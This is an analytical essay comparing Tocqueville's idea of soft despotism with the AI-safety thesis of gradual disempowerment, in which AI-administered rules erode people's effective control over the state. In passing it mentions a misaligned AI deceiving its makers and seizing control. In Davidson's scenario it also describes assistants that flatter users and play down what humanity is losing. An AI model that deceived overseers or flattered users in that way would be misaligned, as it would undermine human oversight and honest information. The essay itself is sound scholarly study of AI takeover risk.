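# Tocqueville's Soft Despotism and Gradual Disempowerment by AI-Administered Rules

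## What Tocqueville described: mild rule that people believe they chose

In *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described in 1840 a government that would look after its citizens, regulate their lives with many small rules, and leave them believing they were free because they had elected the people in charge. Later readers called this soft despotism. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a similar outcome called gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly and possibly irreversibly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. The comparison raises the question of whether people would still feel in control if AI systems, rather than a human bureaucracy, wrote and enforced the rules they live under.

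Tocqueville (1805–1859) came from a noble family and spent the middle years of his life in French politics, serving briefly as foreign minister in 1849. In 1831 he sailed to the United States with his friend Gustave de Beaumont, on a government commission to study prisons, and stayed about nine months. He published his book in two volumes, in 1835 and 1840. Both deal with what he calls equality of conditions, the disappearance of inherited ranks. Some people are still rich and others poor, but nobody commands or obeys by birth. The pages on despotism come near the end of the second volume, in part four, chapter six.

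Tocqueville argued that the French Revolution removed the classes that had managed local affairs, and that the state took over because nobody else had the organisation or the habits to do so. For that reason he neither praised nor blamed Napoleon for taking control of almost all administration. In America, English settlers had brought trial by jury, a free press and some experience of public business with them. Freedom was therefore long established there before equality developed, and the state never had to step in as a guardian. He feared that the French pattern was the natural one and that the American pattern took effort to maintain.

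### The argument of the chapter

Tocqueville begins the chapter by saying that he came home from America expecting that democratic nations might one day suffer the kind of oppression Rome suffered under its emperors. Five years later he still expected oppression, but of a different kind. In a note of March 1838, included in the Online Library of Liberty's critical edition of *Democracy in America*, he dismisses the picture in his first volume as hackneyed and "false". The emperors could rob or kill anyone they liked, but their violence fell on a few people, and most provinces ran their own affairs. No ruler of the past had tried to direct every subject by one set of detailed rules.

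According to Tocqueville, any earlier ruler who had thought of directing every subject by uniform rules would soon have given up, because he lacked information and good administrative machinery and, above all, because a society of unequal ranks stood in the way. Equality was removing this largest obstacle. In a passage he later cut, Tocqueville addressed the other two, writing that public administration was everywhere becoming cleverer and stronger. AI reduces the same two obstacles, since a system that can read every file and answer every application gives an administration information and capacity that no nineteenth-century ministry had.

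He then describes the people who would live under this new kind of rule. They are alike and equal, and busy with small pleasures. They are attached to their families and a few friends, so they need not be lonely, but they feel no tie to their fellow citizens. He explains in an earlier chapter that people without superiors, inferiors or standing partners fall back on themselves, and private life takes up nearly all their time and energy. Their independence makes them proud, but they are also weak and sometimes want help. Their neighbours are just as weak, so they turn to the state.

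Tocqueville describes an "immense and tutelary power" standing above this crowd, one that looks after adults as a guardian looks after children. He calls it "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It keeps people safe, foresees what they need, eases their pleasures, directs their industry and divides their inheritances. A parent does much of this too, but to prepare the child to grow up, whereas this government would keep its people in childhood for good. It wants them to be happy, but only if it alone provides their happiness and judges it. Citizens have fewer and fewer occasions to choose anything, and they get worse at choosing.

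After taking hold of people one by one, the government covers all of society with a network of small, complicated, uniform rules that even the most energetic people cannot get through. People's wills are "softened, bent, and guided" rather than broken. Officials seldom force people to act but constantly keep them from acting, so much of the damage consists of things that never happen, such as a business nobody starts or an association nobody founds. This damage has no obvious victim, which is one reason it would be hard to protest against.

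Tocqueville thought all of this could exist alongside elections. His contemporaries wanted both to be led and to stay free, and they tried to satisfy both wishes by electing a single, all-powerful guardian. Citizens leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it. Many people he knew were content with this arrangement, but Tocqueville was not, because he cared less about who commanded him than about having to obey.

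Tocqueville conceded that a guardian whom the people elect is far better than an unaccountable person or body with the same powers. Oppression may be heavier under an elected government, he wrote, but it degrades people less, because each citizen "may still imagine" that in obeying he obeys only himself. In a marginal note that he struck out of his manuscript, reproduced in the Online Library of Liberty edition, he wondered whether this might be the best course, and the only kind of liberty, that equality allows. In the printed chapter, he argued that voting occasionally cannot preserve abilities that people otherwise have no occasion to use, and that voters who have given up directing their own affairs will soon choose badly. He found it absurd that governments should think citizens unfit to handle minor local matters, where common sense is enough, and then trust them to choose the rulers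 of the whole country.

### Five conditions that keep people content

*Felt control is* how far people believe that they, or representatives they chose, direct the rules they live under. *Effective control* is how far people's wishes would actually change those rules or their enforcement. Suppose a town makes its shops close at six. If the rule would change once residents came to prefer eight, they have effective control over it. If it would stay at six regardless, they have none, even if six suits everybody today. A good guardian can therefore give people exactly what they want for years while they have no effective control. People can also have effective control without feeling it, as when they feel helpless about a rule that a few letters of complaint would have overturned.

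Tocqueville never lists the things that would keep felt control high while effective control fell. His text contains at least five.

Most obviously, people believe they chose this rule because they elect their guardians. Tocqueville writes that they "console themselves" for living under guardianship with the thought that they picked the guardians. In a draft printed in the Online Library of Liberty edition, he imagines what he would do if he secretly favored absolute power but had to grant his country the forms of liberty. He would let one great national assembly debate war, peace and finance, but he would never let the inhabitants of a canton settle their own business. Liberty would then exist in the laws without ever becoming a habit. The draft suggests that a national vote could make people feel much more in control while giving them little actual control.

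Each citizen puts up with the chain because he sees "the people at large" holding the other end, rather than a particular person or class. Some chapters earlier, Tocqueville had argued that a man in a democratic age hates to obey his neighbour, whose ability he doubts and whose power he envies. He does not envy the state, and whatever he hands over to it he also takes away from his neighbours. Halikias (2025), in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*, bases his reading on this point. He argues that people who reject every personal master accept impersonal discipline from public opinion, the market and the bureaucracy because none of these looks like a master. He confines the argument to free white men, the only Americans of the 1830s to whom the talk of equality plainly applied. One of Tocqueville's drafts adds that the person or class running the administrative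 machine can change while the machine stays the same. Citizens who argue about who should run it may therefore feel very engaged in politics while leaving the machine as it is.

The rules are small, so hardly any one of them is worth fighting. They are also uniform, so nobody can complain of being singled out, and Tocqueville thought that people used to equality took offence at the faintest difference in treatment. Uniformity also suits governments, he says, because one rule for everybody spares officials from looking into countless individual cases. A government that could easily look into every case would have less need of uniform rules, and if it stopped using them it would lose whatever acceptance uniformity had brought.

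The power is also mild, and it gives people security, comfort and help that they could lose by quarrelling with it. According to Tocqueville, equality has also disposed them to see the whole arrangement as a benefit. He was blunter in his drafts and notes. "Only novice despots are enemies of joy," he wrote in a notebook. He considered the petty princes of southern Europe clumsy despots because they made life miserable for harmless subjects, and he thought people would tolerate a violation of their rights more readily than a disturbance of their comforts.

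The last condition is that people have lost the habit of acting together. In the chapter before the one on despotism (in the Online Library of Liberty edition), Tocqueville says that citizens of a democracy can resist the central power only by associating, so governments dislike any association they do not control. Citizens often look on associations with secret fear and jealousy themselves, and fail to defend them even though they need them. His remedies therefore include local self-government, free associations, strong courts and a free press.

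Of these five conditions, elections and the absence of a visible master produce the belief that the people are in charge. Small rules, comfort and isolation do little to produce that belief, but they keep it from being tested. The conditions don't have to occur together. A government could be mild and generous without being elected, or elected and harsh, and there is no reason to assume that replacing clerks with AI would leave all five as they were.

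### Would people notice?

Writers often say that the subjects of soft despotism cannot see it. Barry Popik's *Soft Despotism*, a web page on the history of the phrase, quotes an encyclopaedia entry in which this despotism is "not obvious to the people" and gives them the illusion of control. In an interview featured by National Review, the historian Paul Rahe described government help spreading through a society "without anyone's quite noticing what's going on". Halikias writes of an "invisible" form of dependence, although the servants and employees in his account partly see through the pretence that they are their employers' equals.

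The chapter is hard to reconcile with this. Tocqueville writes that subjection in minor affairs "breaks out every day" and "is felt by the whole ...". He contrasts it with obedience in a few great matters, which shows itself only now and then and weighs on few people. In Henry Reeve's Victorian translation, this daily subjection "does not drive men to resistance"; in the newer translation of the critical edition, it does not drive them to "despair". The words describe somewhat different states of mind, but in both versions the subjection thwarts people at every turn until they give up using their own will.

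The gloss has some basis elsewhere in the book. Tocqueville says that equality leads nations towards servitude by a secret road, which they follow "without perceiving its drift". In the chapter before the one on despotism, he says that citizens give up one piece of independence after another almost without knowing it. He explains that the men of his time saw thrones falling and thought that was all that was happening, though the same people who trampled on a king would obey "the slightest will of a clerk".

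These passages are compatible if some are about individual rules and others are about their total. People feel each rule but don't notice the total growing. An applicant knows that an official refused her a permit this morning, but she probably doesn't know how many more permits she needs than her grandmother did, or what her grandmother could have done about a refusal.

A loss of control can go unopposed in at least three ways, all of which Tocqueville describes, though he does not separate them. People may not notice it, as when administration grows slowly. They may notice it but excuse it, as when they tell themselves that they chose their guardians. Or they may resent each instance but find it too small to oppose.

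These differences matter for interpreting evidence. A person who has not noticed the loss of control will say that she is in control, and facts might change her mind. A person who excuses the loss already knows the facts and will say that the country voted for this. To change his mind, someone would have to show that the vote does not affect the rules in question. A person worn down by small rules may tell an interviewer how powerless she feels and still comply. More information would not help her, because she needs a way to join her complaint to other people's, which the loss of association takes away. The first two people feel in control and the third does not, but none of them protests. Researchers therefore can't infer much about whether people feel in control from the absence of protest, or about whether they will soon resist from a survey full of complaints.

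### The name, and disputes over the reading

Tocqueville did not coin "soft despotism". Barry Popik reports that the phrase appears nowhere in *Democracy in America*. The earliest use he found is in an 1833 novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton, where it describes the power of love. The earliest he found in connection with Tocqueville is in Leo Strauss and Joseph Cropsey's *History of Political Philosophy* (1963), which puts "soft" in quotation marks, as the scholar Marvin Zetterbaum also did in 1967. The misattribution is widespread. The Washington Examiner's *Consequential Ideas*, a review of a book by Rahe, credits Tocqueville with the term and supplies a French original, *despotisme doux*. ISI's *Tocqueville Said This Would Happen* correctly notes that the phrase is used by scholars rather than by Tocqueville.

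Tocqueville was unhappy with every name he tried. In the published chapter he says that "despotism" and "tyranny" do not fit, and that since he cannot name the thing, he must define it. A draft calls "despotism" an unfortunate word because its old meaning does not match his new one. He kept using it anyway. The Online Library of Liberty's *Tocqueville on the "New Despotism" (1837)* records the phrase "new despotism" in an 1837 draft. The later label, "soft despotism", is a fair summary of a servitude he called regular, quiet and gentle, though it tends to make people forget the daily friction.

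Scholars also disagree about how far the chapter is a forecast. In an exchange in *Soft Despotism, Democracy's Drift* (Rahe, Ceaser and West 2009), Rahe argues that Tocqueville had France in mind but that the United States has since caught the "French disease". He says that Americans still vote, and states and school boards still exist, but unelected officials devise nearly all federal regulations, and local governments follow federal orders in return for money. In his view, the belief that Americans govern themselves is becoming a pretence. Rahe makes a reasonable case that administration has grown. It is harder to establish that citizens have become passive, and the strength of the political movement against the administrative state, to which Rahe belongs, is some evidence that they have not.

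The chapter reads more like a warning than a forecast. Tocqueville writes in conditionals (*if* despotism were to establish itself), and in the next chapter he calls the dangers formidable but not insurmountable and says he would not have written the book if he had thought freedom impossible. His drafts in the Online Library of Liberty edition show that he chose his picture partly for its effect. Nobody feared a new Caesar any more, so he decided to stay close to what readers could see around them and to aim for the truth that was easiest to grasp and "most useful", even if it was not the most complete. Anyone who quotes the chapter as a successful prediction is relying on a passage he shaped to frighten people into preventing what it describes. In another draft he does make a prediction, but only about peoples who follow nothing except the instincts that equality gives them.

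A related dispute is over whether soft despotism is distinct from the tyranny of the majority, the danger for which the 1835 volume is best known. Under majority tyranny, the majority silences dissenters, mostly through the pressure of opinion. Jividen (2024), in *Tocqueville, Hayek, and American Intellectual Conservatism*, treats the two as separate dangers. Halikias finds them closely connected, since in both cases people who trust no individual's judgment give way to an impersonal mass. This disagreement is part of a longer one over whether the volumes of 1835 and 1840 are one work or two, which the Online Library of Liberty's *Tocqueville and Democracy* traces to a 1964 article by Seymour Drescher. Tocqueville's loose vocabulary complicates the matter, since he did not distinguish "despotism" from "tyranny" as earlier writers had, as *Tocqueville on Threats to Liberty in Democracies*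 (2006) points out.

The two dangers Tocqueville described, majority tyranny and tutelary power, differ in who has effective control. A tyrannical majority does change the rules, and the minority suffers for it, whereas under a tutelary power the majority's wishes may change very little. An electorate living under either could describe its situation as the rule of the people.

The longest-running argument is about the welfare state. In a new 1956 preface to *The Road to Serfdom*, his 1944 book against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek answered critics who had pointed out that Britain had gone through several years of socialist government without becoming totalitarian. As Jividen recounts, Hayek replied that the main effect of extensive government control is a slow change in the character of a people. He cited a survey of the young, then quoted Tocqueville on the new kind of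 servitude. The reply is faithful to Tocqueville's chapter, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because a country that looks free may always be undergoing a change that is not yet visible.

The left has a version of the argument too. According to Halikias, the political theorist Sheldon Wolin held that state and market together administer a people who have stopped acting politically, and that welfare programmes make marginal groups less able to resist. Zetterbaum objected in 1967 that twentieth-century regimes that professed equality had been anything but soft, and that Tocqueville had badly underestimated the human capacity for violence. If he is right, mildness is the least secure of the five conditions, and a government that nobody can resist might not stay mild.

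Tocqueville did not oppose administration as such, though most of the welfare-state readings assume he did. Sawyer (2019) questions that assumption in *Tocqueville, Theorist of the State*, and Sawyer's best evidence is from New England. Tocqueville noted with some fascination that the law there went into "the minutest details". It forbade people to travel on Sundays without a reason, and town officers called selectmen approved sewers and decided where slaughterhouses could stand. If having many petty rules were enough to make a despotism, Massachusetts in 1831 would have been one, yet Tocqueville admired it. The difference was that the townspeople took part. They chose the officers who applied the rules from among themselves, met them in the street, and might hold the same office the following year. On this reading, the number of rules matters much less than whether the people who live under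 them take any part in making and applying them.

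## How gradual disempowerment could reach a democratic state

The Massachusetts towns that Tocqueville admired could not have run without their residents, who served as selectmen and jurors. A rule that enough of them refused to apply would soon have lapsed. More broadly, researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment think that modern institutions serve people fairly well partly because they still depend on them, and that AI could change this.

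The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that first circulated in a longer version in January 2025. Most earlier writing about catastrophe from AI imagined a sudden takeover, in which a powerful system deceives its makers and seizes control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow decline that could happen without such a system, as companies, ministries and households hand work to AI for ordinary reasons. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had sketched a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019).

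### Votes, and being needed

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate acts of explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The rest is *implicit alignment*, the pressure institutions are under to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.

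Suppose a government triples the fee for a building permit. Voters can punish it at the next election if they remember and an opposition party takes up the matter. Long before then, and without anyone having to organise it, builders put up extensions without permits, clerks let hardship cases through, and the finance ministry sees revenue from construction fall. If an AI system replaced the clerks, their leniency would disappear. If the state no longer relied on builders for revenue, the finance ministry would have less reason to care whether they were building.

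David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, stresses this second kind of pressure most. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an August 2025 interview. He said that liberal democracy resulted more from competition than from moral progress. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies, and other countries had to follow.

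This is a large historical claim, and the thesis does not depend on all of it. Being needed has often failed to protect people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people and treated them terribly. Being needed gives people leverage only where they are free to withhold what others need from them, and laws and votes usually secure that freedom. So explicit control and implicit alignment support each other, and it is hard to say how much of either would survive alone.

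According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI weakens both implicit alignment and explicit control. It weakens implicit alignment directly, by doing work that people used to do. It weakens explicit control less directly, because votes are still cast and counted, but voters and ministers increasingly rely on AI systems for their options, advice and information. AI could also make existing faults worse by pursuing an institution's goals more effectively. For example, an agency with a target for clearing its backlog already has some reason to reject difficult applications unread, and an AI system built to meet that target would pursue it more thoroughly than human staff do.

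### What a state gets from its citizens

The chapter on states names three things for which a government depends on its people: tax revenue, security forces and the legal system.

Rich countries raise much of their tax revenue from wages and from what wage earners spend. This gives their governments a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work, even if they don't care about people's welfare. If AI systems and their owners produced most of the income, a government could collect its revenue from a few companies, and the prosperity of everyone else would matter less to its budget.

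A government that orders its security forces to break up a protest risks officers calling in sick, firing over people's heads or changing sides, because some may have relatives in the crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove most of that risk.

Judges, inspectors, clerks and jurors decide what a rule means in cases its drafters never thought of. They bring their society's ordinary sense of fairness to these decisions, and when a law violates it badly enough, they find ways around the law. If AI systems drafted, interpreted and applied the laws, people would have fewer opportunities to do this.

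These dependencies could weaken at different times. A country would have to automate most of its economy to stop relying on wage taxes, and it would need capable robots to stop relying on police officers. It needs only systems that read and write well to automate its legal paperwork. A state could therefore still need its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers long after it had stopped needing them to make and apply rules. People would then keep a good deal of leverage over how well the state treated them, but have much less say in the rules.

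### Why governments would hand over the work

Kulveit and colleagues give three incentives for a state to adopt AI: competition with other states, administrative efficiency and greater control over its population.

As in an arms race, a government that insists on human deliberation at every step may fall behind a rival that does not, first in defence and intelligence and later in economic policy. Duvenaud expects this competitive pressure to constrain whichever party wins so tightly that the party disempowers the population regardless of its programme. He told Wiblin that he does not particularly fear one party taking power and keeping it.

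Efficiency matters more in the offices that most people deal with. No foreign rival threatens a land registry or a school admissions office, but both have budgets and backlogs. An office might begin by having an official check every decision that an AI system prepares. When the checks turn up few errors, the official checks only a sample, and later only appeals, and when she retires nobody fills the post. Nobody ever decides to transfer power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which institutions that regard human judgment as an expensive bottleneck have good reason to remove it.

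Of these incentives, only enhanced control involves a wish to dominate anyone, and even that can look respectable, because tools for finding dissidents can also catch tax evaders. A government that didn't want to dominate anyone would still have the other two incentives.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most detailed critique of the thesis, singles out the prediction that institutions will come to see human decision-making as an "inefficiency or security risk". He thinks institutions will be right to see it that way. If AI systems become far more capable than people, he says, letting people make the big decisions would be like letting a ten-year-old make them. Tocqueville also compared citizens to children, but to make the opposite point. A government that always knew better than its citizens would never have an occasion to hand anything back to them.

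### Better services and emptier votes

The paper distinguishes two possible outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms, which the paper illustrates with oil-rich states that hardly need to tax their people. In relative disempowerment, which most resembles Tocqueville's soft despotism, people live well but have little influence over how they are governed. Benefits arrive on time, permits take minutes, elections take place on schedule and ministers sign the laws. But politicians use AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and, in a phrase that Davidson quotes, "what the law even is". AI systems also carry out much of the law.

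Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He thinks this need not be bad at first, since good politicians already rely on human advisers. He told Wiblin that politicians who use AI will be more effective and that, for a while, voters will feel better represented. On this account, voters could feel more in control while their effective control begins to fall.

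He expects frustration later, when people will fear for their jobs and every candidate will promise to keep humans in charge. The promises will fail because no government has a workable way to slow automation, and voters will turn to the next candidate who makes the same promises.

Tocqueville describes citizens who face friction every day but find consolation in voting, whereas in Duvenaud's version daily business goes smoothly and voting disappoints people. If Duvenaud is right, researchers would learn very little about whether people feel in control by measuring their satisfaction with public services, and elections might stop consoling people well before they stopped taking place.

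### How the economy and culture add to the pressure

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. People who no longer earn wages have less money to spend on campaigns, newspapers and lawsuits, and they gain little by striking if nobody needs their work. The owners of AI systems have more money to spend and can press for laws that favour further automation. Meanwhile, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and may come to provide much of their companionship. If this makes leaving decisions to AI seem natural or admirable, voters will ask for more of it, and governments will have a popular mandate to provide it.

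*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies people who leave chatbot conversations with distorted beliefs or values that are not really their own, and connects these individual cases to gradual disempowerment. A team of people and AI systems could outcompete all-human teams even if its work no longer reflected what its human members cared about. More and more of the economy and culture would then reflect values that nobody had chosen.

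Davidson finds the economic part unconvincing. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and distribute the proceeds. AI might produce most culture, but most of the demand would still come from people. Those who filled their days with harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

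Demand is a weak check on culture, because people learn much of what they want from the culture around them. Property and taxes are stronger checks, but both depend on the state. Someone who loses her savings can still work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state income has nothing to fall back on if the government stops protecting that income. As wages disappear, more of what people have depends on whether the state remains accountable to them.

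### Set beside Tocqueville

| | Soft despotism | Gradual disempowerment (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | A mild government that keeps them safe and comfortable | Faster, cheaper and better services |
| Democratic forms | Citizens elect an all-powerful guardian | Elections and offices continue while AI systems draft, interpret and apply the law |
| What drives it | Equality and isolation, which leave people too weak to manage without the state | Competition between states, lower costs and the wish for control |
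| Who rules | An elected government and its officials | Disputed: officeholders, administrative systems or nobody in particular |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, with effort | Perhaps only early on |

The two accounts describe a similar process on the surface but disagree about most of its underlying causes. Tocqueville's process starts with the citizens and their need for help. He also wrote that long wars enlarge the powers of a democratic government, but war is a secondary cause in his book. For Kulveit and colleagues, the pressure can come entirely from outside the country. A country with energetic citizens and active associations might still automate its administration because its neighbours had.

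Tocqueville's remedies, such as local self-government and free associations, address isolation and passivity. They don't make human clerks cheaper to employ or make it safer for a state to lag behind its rivals. Gradual disempowerment therefore needs other remedies, such as a treaty or law that limits what governments hand over to AI. Tocqueville's remedies might still help indirectly, because people who are used to acting together are better placed to demand such limits.

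Tocqueville's guardian was clearly an elected government that people could name. Writers on AI give several answers about who would rule. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI systems to the secretariat of an old imperial court. The ruler keeps the throne and the ceremonies, while the officials who filter his reports and prepare his drafts decide what he can know and choose. Davidson thinks the people who hold formal power would keep it, so a small group would rule in fact as well as in name. A third possibility, closer to the view of Kulveit and colleagues, is that nobody would rule. Each system would serve the targets and continued growth of its own institution, and a minister who objected would have little effect.

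Citizens would be in different positions in these cases. If a small group rules, a crowd or a court can at least identify its members. If the secretariat is captured, a determined minister could in principle demand the raw files. If nobody rules, people have no one to petition, and Tocqueville's observation that they tolerate a power with no visible master would apply more fully than it ever did to a French ministry.

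Tocqueville and Sahoo both describe people losing abilities through disuse, but Tocqueville was more hopeful that people could recover. Sahoo argues that the more people delegate, the less able they are to judge what they have delegated, until they lack the expertise and the standing to contest it. The difference may depend on what remains after a skill is lost. A French commune that had forgotten how to run its own affairs could learn again from a neighbour or a book, and the prefect who ran them in the meantime was no cleverer than the villagers. If AI had run an administration for thirty years, people who wanted to take it back might find that nobody alive understood it, and that any human replacement worked noticeably worse on the first day.

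### Would AI systems warn people?

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment depends on AI systems being badly aligned. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and truthful assistants more intelligent than any human adviser would warn them if they were about to lose control. He sees no reason for them to compete so hard that they all end up powerless, because few parties would have to agree, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them make and verify a deal. He guesses that a world in which alignment succeeds but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, according to the summary of his interview with Wiblin. These are personal guesses about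 different events, but they show how much well-informed people disagree.

Defenders of the thesis ask whom the assistants would be aligned with. A ministry's system would presumably serve the ministry. If it served the minister personally, and systems across the government served the president personally, the country would be close to one-man rule, and officials and citizens would both have reason to resist. So governments would probably align their systems with institutions, and an institution can prosper while the people nominally in charge do little more than sign documents. Ordinary citizens might have loyal assistants too, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to speak for people. But Duvenaud doubts governments would let the public have systems powerful enough to organise effective protest, and expects states to keep the best ones for themselves.

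A second reply is that competition could leave people without control even if AI systems are obedient. Suppose two rival groups each have a capable, obedient system. One asks its system to make the group as powerful as possible, while the other asks for the same thing on condition that its human members stay in charge. If that condition weakens the second group and the stronger group wins, the survivors will be the people who gave up control, although both systems did what they were told. This conclusion follows only if the condition weakens the group substantially and the loser is wiped out. If staying in charge reduces a country's strength by one per cent, or if a slightly weaker country can live beside a stronger one, as most countries do, people can keep control. Nobody has a good estimate of how much strength a country would lose. It is also unclear whether bargains become easier or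 harder to reach when every party has a cleverer negotiator.

History supports the defenders' case less than they suggest. Duvenaud cites kings, who once owned everything and became figureheads. But English kings did not lose power without noticing. Parliament beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Duvenaud's other example, the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, fits better. By his account, the landowners had money and connections and could see the new industries growing, but still took little part in them.

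One reply comes from Davidson himself, who tries to build the strongest version of the thesis and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, truthful AI is for sale, but most people prefer systems that flatter them and play down what humanity is losing. Some people use the truthful systems and pass on their warnings, but others take the warnings as an attack on their status. No AI system in the scenario seeks power, and the people would say they felt well informed.

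Davidson agrees that a state that stopped needing its citizens' labour would have less reason to look after them, and that power could then pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. He denies only that this small group would lose power as well. On both views, citizens could lose the ability to change the rules by voting.

He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might increase people's "effective control of the situation", because the outcomes would be closer to what they wanted. He could be right. In the town that closes its shops at six, a system that changed the hour whenever residents wished would give them effective control without meetings. But they would have that control only as long as the system kept following their preferences. If it stopped, residents who had given up taking part would have no means of their own to correct it.

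### Would governments adopt it so readily?

Another objection is that governments move slowly and keep people in charge. Ministries take years to buy software, many laws require a named official to decide, and judges can strike down decisions that nobody can explain. Jedlička (2026) makes the most developed case of this kind in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences. He says that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the force that moves history and include only feedback that makes matters worse, so the society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In real societies, he argues, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and counter-movements, and adopt technologies at different speeds in different countries. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can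 still choose whether to walk through.

Jedlička expects the trend to branch, reverse or jump, which is a good corrective to the picture of a smooth decline but less reassuring than it sounds. He thinks that anticipation of very powerful AI could alone set off major social conflict, and his list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which would favour the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues also expect opposition to be weak, because strikes, tax revolts and disobedience by officials lose force when the state no longer needs the people involved. They doubt that noticing the problem would be enough to stop it.

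Slow adoption would help by giving a country years in which some offices used AI heavily and others did not, so people could compare the two while some officials still knew how to do the work. This is close to Davidson's advice to leave most of the problem until it begins to show, when people will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. That advice is sound if people can see the early losses in time to reverse them. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline may consist of changes too subtle to detect until people have already given up their authority.

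Human direction of AI systems is a weaker safeguard than governments' slowness to adopt them. Requiring an official's signature does not ensure that the official exercised judgment before signing. Officials can also ask a chatbot for a first draft without waiting for a procurement process, so drafting and legal interpretation may change faster than the pace of formal adoption suggests.

### Can anyone test it?

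Like Hayek's thesis about slow changes in a people's character, gradual disempowerment is hard to test, and for the same reason. If elections, prosperity and contented citizens are compatible with it, a critic may reasonably ask what would count as evidence against it. Davidson finds the discussion too abstract to judge and asks for concrete cases in which institutions would have strong incentives to harm people, for example by stopping food production.

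*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number between 0 (no meaningful agency) and 1 (strong influence), and acknowledges that choosing the number involves value judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. A single number also hides how influence is divided among people. A country in which forty officials decide everything might get the same score as one in which forty million voters each have a little say. The paper distinguishes low influence at a given moment from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way of regaining their influence. Researchers could in principle measure current influence, but they could confirm that disempowerment was permanent only after it was too late to act on the finding.

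It is also uncertain how much influence voters have now. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions already depart from what people want. If voters already have little influence, they have less to lose to AI.

Some of the thesis's supporters are trying to make it measurable. The summary of Duvenaud's interview with Wiblin mentions a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a project to track how much agency people are losing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests following the same institutions over many years, once there is a clearer definition of what to look for.

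Researchers can already roughly test the part of the thesis that concerns public rules. In a state where AI systems draft and apply most of the rules, they could look at cases where public opinion shifted against the responsible agency's targets. If the rules usually followed opinion within a few years, that would be evidence against the thesis. If the rules followed the targets under governments of every party, and ministers who tried to change the rules could not, that would be evidence that people still had elections but had lost most of the control that elections are meant to give them.

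## The view that AI would make the loss of control harder to see

People under the government Tocqueville imagined felt their subjection every day in minor affairs. It wore them down, but they knew that something was governing them. Some writers argue that people would lose this knowledge if AI administered the rules. The rules would direct them at least as closely, but they would seldom encounter a form, an official or a refusal, so they would have few occasions to ask who had decided what.

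### An assistant that goes first

Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* starts from the two dangers in Tocqueville's book, soft despotism and the tyranny of the majority. In his day, the state managed people's affairs while public opinion shaped their thoughts, and this separation left people a little room for independence. An AI assistant could do both. It can fill in a form and also suggest what its user should think about the matter, and it does this privately, "one person at a time".

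The essay illustrates this with Elena, an invented journalist. She first asks an assistant to summarise long documents and sharpen her interview questions. She then turns to it earlier and earlier in her work, until it is helping to decide what the story is. She files faster, her editor is delighted, and she "has never felt more like she's thinking for herself". But her rivals ask the same assistant and get the same consensus, so nobody writes the story that would have broken with it.

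Cosmos Institute explains Elena's mistake by separating agency, which is getting things done, from autonomy, which is working out one's own reasons. She has gained agency and lost autonomy, but she notices only the gain. Citizens could make the same mistake. Someone whose assistant files her taxes, summarises the council's plans and tells her which candidate suits her might feel better equipped for public life than her parents were.

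The essay answers the objection that teachers, parents and traditions also shape people's judgment before they can use it. A good teacher sets questions to prepare pupils to set their own, whereas a tutelary power does nothing to end people's dependence on it. Tocqueville draws this contrast between a parent and a guardian, and it suggests testing any AI tool by whether people who have used it for a year can do more without it than they could before.

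Elena's story is plausible, but it doesn't involve a state. Competing assistants might also disagree with one another, and a journalist who keeps filing the same story as everyone else has a commercial reason to notice. The general evidence that AI makes people passive is mixed. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, writes that generative AI induces passivity and deference, especially in people who know little about it. She cites two newspaper articles for this, but the headline of one is only about such people being more likely to use AI, not to defer to it. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* cites studies in which heavy reliance on AI weakened people's problem-solving, but also studies in which simple prompts to reflect improved their critical thinking. The effect therefore depends a good deal on how developers design the tools.

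### Authority without an author

Matthew Crawford, who trained as a political theorist, is more concerned with institutions. In *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy* (American Affairs, 2019), he argues that people put up with decisions no identifiable person has made because liberal societies have taught them to. Since the English Revolution, liberals have assumed that anyone with discretion will eventually abuse it, and have tried to replace personal judgment with rules. An algorithm seems to complete this project because it has no relatives to favour and no moods. People who are suspicious of a visible boss and used to deferring to rules will accept what Crawford calls "authorless control".

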